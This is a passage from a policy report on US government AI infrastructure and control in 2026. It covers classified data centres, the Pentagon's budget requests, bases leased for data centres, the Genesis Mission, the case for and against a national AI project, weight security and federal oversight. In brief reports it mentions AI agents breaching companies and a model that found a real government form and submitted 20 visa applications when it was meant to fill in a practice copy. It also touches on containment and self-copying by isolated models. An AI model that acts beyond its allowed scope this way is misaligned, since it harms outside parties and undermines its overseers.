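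One safety advantage of isolation is that a model without an internet connection cannot attack outside computers or send a copy of itself elsewhere, unless someone carries the data out. For a government worried about what its own models might do, an air-gapped site could be among the safer places to run them.

The US government could also stop work at its own classified sites fairly easily, because it knows where they are and can withdraw their accreditation. It would be harder to prove to anyone else that the work had stopped. A foreign government would have to take the US government's word for it or send inspectors into rooms that contain nuclear secrets.

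## Military-owned data centres and private ones on military bases

The Pentagon is trying to get more computing power in two ways. It has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars to build its own data centres, partly because of the chip shortage on classified networks. By late November 2026 Congress had not provided the money. The Pentagon is also offering land on its bases to companies that would build data centres with their own money. This plan does not need an appropriation, and the Army expects the first leased site to open by September 2027.

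### The AI Arsenal request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $29.5 billion for a programme called the AI Arsenal in its budget for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the money would pay for several "hardened" data centres, built at the same time and all accredited as SCIFs, and a first set of AI chips and supercomputers to fill them. The new centres would replace "scattered clusters" of chips.

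Some reports gave a larger figure. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, wrote of $46 billion for a "multi-year effort" to build a sovereign AI arsenal. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". A table at the back divides this into $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, $4.2 billion for equipment for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, and $12.3 billion for that agency's operating budget. The Pentagon asked for all $46 billion in a single year's budget, though it would presumably take several years to spend.

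The $46 billion would also pay for regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some next to combatant commands, and for small data centres in containers that troops could take with them. The government would own most of this, but some of the money is for facilities that contractors own and operate.

The overview also mentions a "strategic training core", which suggests that the Pentagon wants to train models at some of these sites as well as run them. This could mean fine-tuning commercial models on classified data, which an official had described a month earlier, or something more ambitious. When DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* asked about the timeline and overall vision, an official replied that the infrastructure would be essential for AI across the federal government, which doesn't clarify what kind of training is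 planned.

It is also unclear who would pay for the next set of chips. The AI Arsenal falls under an equipment budget line that also covers many other programmes. In the Pentagon's regular spending plans, that entire line is at most $440 million a year from 2028 to 2031. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so without another large appropriation the new data centres would have the same problem the intelligence agencies had in 2026.

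### How much computing the money would buy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The Pentagon's AI Arsenal request is about 4 percent of that, or 15 days of the four companies' planned spending. Not all of their spending is on AI, but they spend on this scale every year, while the Pentagon has made this request only once.

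The New Carlisle data centre cost about $38 million per megawatt. At that price, the $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal would buy about 780 megawatts, a little under two-thirds of the 1,246 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for this one commercial site had risen from about 946 megawatts in September, an increase of more than a third of what the whole AI Arsenal might provide.

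The Pentagon would probably get less than 780 megawatts, because hardened buildings with SCIF accreditation cost more than ordinary ones, and New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which are probably cheaper for Amazon than Nvidia's. If the secure sites cost 50% more per megawatt, the money would buy about 520 megawatts. Split evenly across five sites, for example, that would be roughly 100 megawatts each.

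Even 520 megawatts would be an enormous increase for classified work. If it delivered as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would match about 240 copies of Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer. It would also be enough for the classified fine-tuning that could continue during a halt on large training runs. But the data centres would take at least a year or two to build, and probably longer to accredit, while commercial sites kept growing. The request looks large enough to make the military a serious user of frontier models, and perhaps a trainer of specialised ones, but too small for the Pentagon to compete with frontier developers.

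### What Congress has enacted

Congress normally votes on defence spending in annual appropriations bills, but the Pentagon requested all of the $46 billion as part of a separate $350 billion package. Republican leaders considered passing that package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The regular budget request has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", but the amount is zero.

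Many in Congress, including Republicans, disliked this approach. The House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" to fund major purchases through a separate bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In July the House voted 216 to 214 for a reconciliation plan of only $95 billion. Texas Public Radio's *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (2026) reports that more than $70 billion of this was for the war with Iran and $12 billion was for farmers. The remaining sum, less than $13 billion, would have covered less than half of the AI Arsenal.

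The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save parts of the package by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Judging from the committee's *Defense, 2027*, most of that was for munitions, missile defence, fighter aircraft and drones, which would have left little for data centres. The committee moved the F-35 fighter into the regular bill because the programme needs money every year. That reasoning is awkward for the AI Arsenal, because data centres also need money every year as their chips become outdated.

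The government has meanwhile been running on a temporary funding measure. Defense Daily's *Senate's CR Has Ship Construction Exemption, Forgoes White House's Battleship, Munitions Requests* describes a Senate proposal for a stopgap bill lasting until December 11. Such bills usually fund existing programmes rather than new ones. At least the $4.2 billion part of the AI request is new, since Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports no money for it in the two previous years.

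By November, time was running out for the bill, which only Republicans supported, because Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January. Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill* reports that President Trump told senators to act "IMMEDIATELY". John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said it was an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP's $350 Billion, Coons Says* reports that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, saw "no path forward". Coons has a reason to say this because he opposes the bill, but Thune was also unsure it would pass. The Pentagon might still get some of the money through a regular bill, though probably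 much less than $46 billion.

### Fort Bliss and Dugway

In late March 2026 the Army conditionally chose developers for enhanced use leases at two bases and began exclusive talks with them. *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), a Chinese article by 李 that draws on the *Financial Times*, describes both plans. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas. CyrusOne, a data centre company part-owned by the investment firm KKR, would have about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion. The Army expects Fort Bliss to start operating in fiscal 2027 and Dugway in 2029.

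The developers would finance, build and run the sites, and remove them at the end. The Army would receive computing power in exchange for its land. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said Fort Bliss would be the Pentagon's first "hyperscale" data centre, meaning one as large as those the largest cloud companies use. At New Carlisle's cost per megawatt, though, $2 billion would buy only about 53 megawatts, or 4 percent of Colossus 2. The sites could be considerably larger if the $2 billion excludes chips, which customers may bring themselves.

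The Army's share of the computing could be small. In its later solicitation for other bases, it requires rent worth at least the market value of the lease, and it prefers to receive this in kind. That minimum may be low because remote land is cheap. If the land at Fort Bliss were worth $10,000 an acre, all 1,384 acres would be worth about $14 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the project. The Army can try to negotiate for more than the minimum, but a developer with other places to build has little reason to give away much of its capacity.

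The Air Force invited proposals for data centres on five more bases in 2025, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, and later looked for developers at three sites in Alaska. Most of these projects had no contract when 李 wrote. The National Law Review (2026) says the 2025 solicitations had "mixed results" because developers were wary of federal lease terms, environmental reviews and base security when they could build on comparable private land.

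### Nine more bases

On November 19, 2026, the Army invited proposals for another nine bases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists them: Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas, Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, Fort Rucker in Alabama, Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington, Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky, Sierra Army Depot in California and Tooele Army Depot in Utah. The leases would run for 25 years, with possible extensions. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027.

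This time the Army mainly wants power plants. A company may propose a power plant, with or without a data centre, but not a data centre alone. If the public grid fails, the developer must be able to start supplying the base within an hour and continue for at least 14 days. According to the National Law Review, the Army favours proposals that can do this for up to 90 days. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most US bases to manage without outside supplies for at least three months, so the Army would be getting private companies to pay for something it needs anyway.

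Limited local infrastructure is another reason to ask for power plants. TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* describes the land at five of the nine bases. Blue Grass offers 358 acres with no water distribution system, crossed by a 69-kilovolt line that could hardly supply a large AI data centre. Tooele's largest plot is 500 acres, but contaminated groundwater restricts drilling there. Fort Rucker offers the most land of the bases with published figures, 903 acres in three plots.

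The Army's first preference for data centres is secure facilities that can support classified work, and its second is very large sites for AI. But it does not promise to buy computing or electricity, and developers have to find their own customers. A developer who builds for classified work without a government customer risks having no agency sponsor the building for accreditation as a SCIF. Developers may therefore design ordinary commercial halls that they could convert later, or wait for an agency to commit first. The AI Arsenal could provide such a commitment, because part of the wider $46 billion request is for computing that contractors own and operate, but that depends on Congress.

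The Energy Department is offering land too. In July 2025 it selected four sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a long history of nuclear work. The law that governs leases on military bases covers only the military departments, so the Energy Department has to lease its land under other powers.

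### What the landlord can do

The Army leases its land under Section 2667 of Title 10. The section normally limits a lease to five years and lets the military revoke it at any time. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force can allow a longer lease, give up the right to revoke it at will, or both. The secretary must first find that this would promote national defence or serve the public interest.

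A 25-year lease therefore needs a special finding, but it does not automatically remove the Army's right to revoke. Developers will presumably ask the Army to give up that right, since few banks would lend $2 billion for a building that the Army could close at any time. If the secretary agrees, the Army could end the lease only on the grounds written into it, such as unpaid rent. The military's power to stop work at one of these sites would then depend mostly on the terms it put in the lease before construction began.

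A government that wanted to be able to halt AI training on its land could include a lease clause that allows it to suspend particular kinds of computing. The terms that the National Law Review describes include no such clause. They cover power supply, rent, finance, foreign ownership and equipment, which a landlord with a base to run would care about. The Army would also have a reason not to close a data centre if the same developer supplied the base's emergency power.

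The Army would keep control over who enters the base, so it could hinder a tenant by delaying construction workers or maintenance staff. Such delays would do little to stop training that customers run remotely. The developer would lose much more from a revoked lease than its customers would, because the developer could remove its chips but would have to leave behind the buildings and much of the power equipment.

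If the Pentagon owned a data centre, the government could order its own staff and contractors to stop work there without a lease clause. But the government would also be the one that wanted the work done, and no outside landlord or local council could easily object.

### Whether a local ban applies

Local governments have started to consider moratoria on new data centres, as Memphis did in October 2026. Whether a moratorium would apply on a base depends partly on the legal status of the land. Some of the nine bases are federal enclaves, where the federal government has exclusive jurisdiction and state and local authorities have limited power to regulate. A local moratorium would probably not stop construction there.

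The answer is less certain at bases where the state has kept some jurisdiction. The tenant is a private company, and the National Law Review says such projects may still need state and local operating permits. A state might be able to regulate a gas turbine's emissions on federal land even if a county could not ban the building. A nearby city could also refuse to sell the developer water, whatever the status of the land.

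Opponents may have a better chance under federal law. The Army has to complete an environmental review before it signs a lease, and it may also have to consider endangered species and historic sites. People who think the review is inadequate can challenge it in court. A lawsuit could delay a project by months or years. Legislation pending in Congress may change these requirements.

Bases could become more attractive to developers as opposition elsewhere grows. 李 cites an estimate by Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, that local opposition has delayed or cancelled projects worth nearly $156 billion. According to the National Law Review, military land may now have an advantage because developers there face fewer local land-use rules and deal with a more predictable set of authorities. If so, local moratoria could move some AI computing onto military bases without the Pentagon deciding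 to bring it there.

### The objections and the Army's replies

Water is the most immediate concern at Fort Bliss. Procurement documents rate the water risk in the El Paso area as extremely high, and many data centres use large amounts of water for cooling. The Army wants the project to use no net water. John Oliver, an Army official, said it was encouraging Carlyle to look into new wells for El Paso's desalination plant, so that the project might add more water to the local supply than it uses. This could work, but the wells would presumably draw on salty groundwater, so the project would still need water and would offset its use by making more of the region's water usable. For the nine newer bases, the Army says proposals should avoid aquifers and prioritise sources such as recycled industrial water.

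Residents also worry about electricity prices. A study for the state of Virginia, which has many data centres, found that data centres could add $14 to $37 to a household's monthly bill by 2040. The Army replies that developers will have to generate their own power. This should protect households from much of the cost of new power plants, and surplus electricity might lower local rates. It does not eliminate the environmental harm, since the Army will accept gas turbines as well as solar power, batteries and advanced nuclear reactors.

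Some people object to any use of public land for data centres. Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, called for a pause on building them there shortly before the Army published its list of nine bases. In an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania, about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area. The Army argues that it is leasing land it does not use and that taxpayers pay nothing for the buildings. This is a reasonable answer on cost, but a 25-year lease also prevents other uses of the land.

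Secrecy could make all of these objections harder to settle. TechRadar found that published documents on Fort McCoy, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord had disappeared. There may be an innocent reason, such as a correction, but their disappearance left people near those bases with less information about the plans. If a site later takes classified work, its neighbours will not be told what the computers are for.

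The Army requires developers to describe how they will consult local communities, how much opposition they expect and how they would respond to it. This gives residents a chance to comment, but no vote on the lease. Members of Congress have more influence. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that in June the House Appropriations Committee added language to its defence spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases.

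## The Genesis Mission and the proposals for a single national AI project

Some people think the United States should develop frontier models in one secured national project, as it did the atomic bomb, instead of leaving them to private companies. President Trump made the same comparison in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission, a research programme led by the Department of Energy. But Genesis mostly applies AI to science and has little in common with the project those people want.

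### What Genesis consists of

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform where researchers can train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

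The department's national laboratories contribute supercomputers, decades of data, and large facilities such as particle accelerators. Companies provide computing platforms, models and engineers, and universities train researchers, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In December 2025 the department announced Genesis agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. About two months later, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

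The department had already announced several new supercomputers. Nvidia and Oracle were to help build the largest, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. AMD was to supply two machines for Oak Ridge in Tennessee. If a Blackwell chip has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, Solstice would have roughly 15 percent of the computing power that Colossus 2 had in November 2026. That is enough to train substantial models, but the laboratories share such machines among many projects.

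By October 2026 the department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) describes some of the larger ones. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion device, the University of Illinois will look for ways to extract rare-earth elements, and Fermilab will try to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes. The 12 awards averaged about $13 million. Teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them.

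Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, says a shortage of money is limiting it. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other contributions. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Some of the agencies' money may be existing research funding under a new name. Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

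After a year, the department had unveiled its platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI. Gil said the data still needed a huge amount of work and many scientific instruments needed upgrading.

The Army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, the government owned the main sites, and everyone worked towards one weapon. Genesis, by contrast, has projects in all 50 states, and many of the participants own what they invent. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $30 billion in today's money, far more than Congress is considering for Genesis. But Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than 20 times that $30 billion in 2026, so money alone would not put the government ahead of private industry the way it did in the 1940s.

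Genesis also depends on the companies for general-purpose models. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models" (models for particular sciences) and does not authorise the department to take over anyone's weights, chips or staff. A later administration could use the same laboratories and security rules for a more ambitious project, but it would first need much more money from Congress.

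### The argument for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected AI to automate AI research, which would speed up progress greatly and give whoever led it a decisive military advantage. He thought it absurd that a government would leave such a technology to a start-up in San Francisco.

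Aschenbrenner argues that only a state can protect the weights and research methods from China's intelligence services. He also thinks a country needs a secure lead so that it can slow down at the most dangerous point and make its systems safe. Companies racing each other would find it difficult to slow down, and the lead would disappear if a rival stole the weights and methods. He expects companies to join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with its large contractors, rather than be nationalised outright.

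In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating so that suppliers would fill those orders before others.

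The commission's plan would therefore leave the work with companies, possibly at many sites. Its main purpose was to go faster than China. Aschenbrenner wanted speed too, but he cared at least as much about secrecy and control. Speed can conflict with those aims because strict security slows research.

### How Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up

Aschenbrenner gave unusually specific dates. He expected the largest computing cluster of 2026 to draw about a gigawatt and have the computing power of about a million H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in November 2026 was somewhat higher on both measures. He also suggested that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. That looks slightly early if OpenAI was near $70 billion in September, but the forecast was much closer than most people would have guessed in 2024.

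His predictions about the government have been less accurate so far. He thought Washington would become seriously alarmed in 2026 or 2027, which fits the events of 2026 quite well. But he also expected some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure location, and there is no public sign of such a move. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which would be an unusual step for a company preparing to join a secret government project.

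That prediction still has up to two years to come true. His forecasts about chips and money extended existing trends, while his forecast about the government depends on how politicians respond to those trends. The accuracy of his chip and money forecasts is therefore only weak evidence that he is right about the government.

### What the highest level of security would demand

The case for a state project depends heavily on security. Nevo and colleagues describe roughly how large an attack on model weights a site should be able to repel at each of RAND's five security levels.

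| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
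| 5 | One of the most capable states, as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At the fifth level, the weights would stay on an isolated network, and the chips would keep them encrypted even while running the model. Very few people could get near the machines, and the developer would have to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware before delivery. In 2024 the RAND researchers judged that this level was not yet possible and would probably require help from the government's security agencies.

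Even the third level is hard to reach in an ordinary office. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that in October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research and product plans. The charge is unproven, and officials have not said that a foreign state was involved. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American companies. If it is, a lead over China may be worth much less than it appears.

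Nobody has measured how much the fifth level would slow research, so any figure is a guess. If it cut the speed by a quarter, a project that started six months ahead of an unrestricted rival would lose its lead in two years. But if the rival could otherwise steal everything within weeks, the project would still be better off with the security.

Isolation would also cost the developer revenue, because a model on a fully isolated network could not serve the millions of customers who pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' combined revenue was about $135 billion a year, based on figures reported in the summer of 2026. A national project would need public money to replace those sales, or would have to keep selling weaker models from less secure sites. Losing that revenue seems a larger obstacle than the cost of guards and special buildings.

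Security would not be perfect even then. The Manhattan Project had military guards, censored mail and remote sites, but the Soviet Union still got detailed designs for the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

### The danger of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against a Manhattan Project for AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They think rivals would try to stop one country from acquiring the means to dominate them. China, for example, would have good reason to stop an American project, because either its success or an American loss of control over the system could be disastrous for China.

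A rival could begin by spying on the project, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training runs. If this failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers can already do this to each other. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and consider inspections.

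They think a single project makes the danger worse because it puts the most important work in one place and makes the aim of winning explicit. A huge data centre in the desert would be visible from space and impossible to pass off as an ordinary business.

Supporters can reply that private data centres are equally exposed. Epoch AI can estimate the size of Colossus 2 from satellite images, so China's military presumably can too. A state project could at least defend its site with better guards, counter-intelligence and perhaps air defences. This is a fair answer to the argument about visibility, but not to the one about the declaration of intent, because an attack on a company's data centre would be harder to justify than an attack on something the American president had called a race for supremacy.

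It is also unclear whether the threat would work. A rival would need to know when the project was close to success, and important progress might come from a new training method, which satellites could not detect. The project could also spread its computing over several sites. Bombing a data centre on American soil would risk war with a nuclear power, and a government that doubted the promises about AI would probably not take that risk. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, but the project might recover from it in weeks. The argument therefore does not rule out a national project, though it does suggest that combining secrecy with a public promise of victory would be dangerous.

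### Concentrated power and lost scrutiny

If the most capable AI gives its owner great power, a single project would put that power under one command. Competing companies limit one another to some extent, because customers and researchers can leave, and a company can refuse the government. Anthropic rejected two military uses of Claude in 2026 and survived. In a national project, Anthropic's researchers would work for a contractor with one customer, and the president or the defence secretary would decide what the system was used for.

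Aschenbrenner answers that a private chief executive faces even fewer limits. A government has elections, courts and a legislature, and the United States has managed its nuclear weapons through a chain of command for decades. This is a good argument against leaving a decisive technology with one dominant company. It is less convincing while several companies are close competitors, because combining them would remove an existing limit on power.

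Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent AI incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators, and companies that AI agents had breached. If development became secret, most of these sources would disappear or need security clearances. A company attacked by a secret project's AI agents might notice the intrusion without learning who was responsible.

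Congress could appoint inspectors with security clearances and have its intelligence committees oversee the work. This might be better than the voluntary disclosures of 2026, since inspectors could have a legal right to see everything. But it depends on officials telling the overseers that there is something to inspect. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led an inquiry into military spending and agreed, at the war secretary's request, not to investigate the Manhattan Project. He learned its purpose only after he became president.

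### How far the state had gone by December 2026

In 2025 the government was mainly a customer of the AI companies. In 2026 it took several steps towards supervising them, though these fell far short of ownership.

On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on AI and cybersecurity. It directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a secret test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

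The White House had considered going further. An early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he worried the order would hurt American companies in competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

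The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the tests could miss important models if developers refuse to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) objects that an intelligence agency will judge the models by a secret standard, with no required public summary for Congress. There is good reason to keep the test secret, because publishing it would reveal to adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But this does not explain why Congress should not get an unclassified account of how many models the agency tested and what happened next. The NSA also has an interest of its own, because a model that hacks well is useful for spying on foreign networks.

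Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the testing framework in early August, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies. Later that month, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports federal testing but has suggested that the Commerce Department's AI centre might do it. As a civilian tester, the centre could probably publish more than the NSA.

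The administration has also gone beyond this voluntary system by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service does not name the legal power the administration used. The suspension did not necessarily stop Anthropic from training other models, but it shows that a government can sometimes stop the use of a company's product without owning the company.

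On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire external auditors and have a committee of each board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning the promises into law, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027. The auditors will work for the companies, and none of the published commitments would let the government order them to stop training.

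Five days after the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and will consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and wrote the memo behind its exclusion, is one of three vice chairs. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force had no lasting strategy or authorisation from Congress.

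Anthropic soon disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form during tests had instead found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the Force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and asked Michael to design the reporting process. Anthropic may therefore have to report its worst mistakes through a process designed by the official who argued that the company was a danger to the military. A company in that position might be tempted to report as little as possible unless the law protects it from retaliation.

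In mid-October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. It advises them to shut down undesired activity, strengthen containment before resuming, and notify the government. Clayton said the public wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But the Force's main task is to make recommendations, and Clayton said in the same interview that he did not want to hold developers back.

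By early December, the government bought models, tested some of them before release and expected companies to report when something went wrong. It did not direct the companies' research or own their model weights. The steps taken in 2026 fit part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, because companies accepted closer ties with the security agencies more or less voluntarily. More of this relationship may be secret than the public documents suggest. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the government and the companies were working on undisclosed safety measures.

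### Whether one project would be easier to halt

Halting American frontier training in 2026 would have required the agreement of several companies, or a law that Trump would probably have vetoed. With a single national project, the president could order a halt directly, and the researchers would have no domestic competitor to join. The project's leaders would also have less reason to fear that another American developer would overtake them during the pause.

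These advantages help only if the president wants a halt. Both the commission and Aschenbrenner justify the project mainly by the need to beat China, so the project's leaders would have a standing reason to continue whatever the dangers. They would also control most of the information about those dangers. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists started work because they feared a German bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany did not have one, only Joseph Rotblat is known to have left for that reason. The work continued after Germany surrendered, with Japan as the target.

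A private company can be just as unwilling to stop, but people have more ways to pressure it. Its employees can resign and explain why, customers can leave, states can sue, and Congress can hold public hearings. In a secret project, an employee who described the danger to a journalist might go to prison.

China might also refuse to stop its own work, because a halt at a classified site is hard to prove to outsiders. Admitting foreign inspectors would give up some of the secrecy that was much of the reason for creating the project.

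A single project would probably make a halt easier to carry out but less likely to happen. The balance might be different if Congress created the project to manage risk, gave independent inspectors the power to stop a training run, and did not put the military in charge. Neither the commission nor Aschenbrenner proposed such a project.

The government could also make a halt possible without a single project. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. The length of the halt would depend on the security level Congress chose. Requiring RAND's fifth level, which nobody could reach in 2024, might stop frontier training for years, while requiring the third might delay the best-prepared companies by only a few months. Such a rule could appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI itself, though they would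 probably disagree about the level.

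## China's military–civil fusion

Under its policy of military–civil fusion, the Chinese government expects companies and universities to help the armed forces. A Chinese developer seems unlikely to be able to refuse the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) terms, sue and stay in business, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Still, the public record of what the PLA buys is more mixed than the view, held by some in Washington, that every Chinese AI laboratory is in effect a military one. Some of China's leading developers have also trained their models in rented data centres in South-East Asia, an unlikely location for a military project.

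### The policy and its instruments

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military–civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Xi wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and wants civilian suppliers to compete with the arms makers, which have long been inefficient. This history comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They note that Beijing now uses the term less in public, but think its goals have not changed.

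The government has the most direct control over seven public universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, and they work closely with the PLA. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, for example, has a national engineering centre for drones, and Harbin Engineering University lists 59 research institutes, including a joint laboratory with Russia for polar technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organisation, also does military work, as do the arms makers' own research institutes.

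Ordinary universities take part through contracts and cooperation agreements. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the contracts covered tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and working on a maritime "kill-web". The term presumably means a network connecting sensors to weapons.

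The state also invests in companies. A former designer of fighter aircraft founded Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi soon put large sums into it. The company later sold the PLA a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state arms industry supplying a complete military system. A count of the PLA's contracts would not include the regional governments' investment.

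### What the PLA buys

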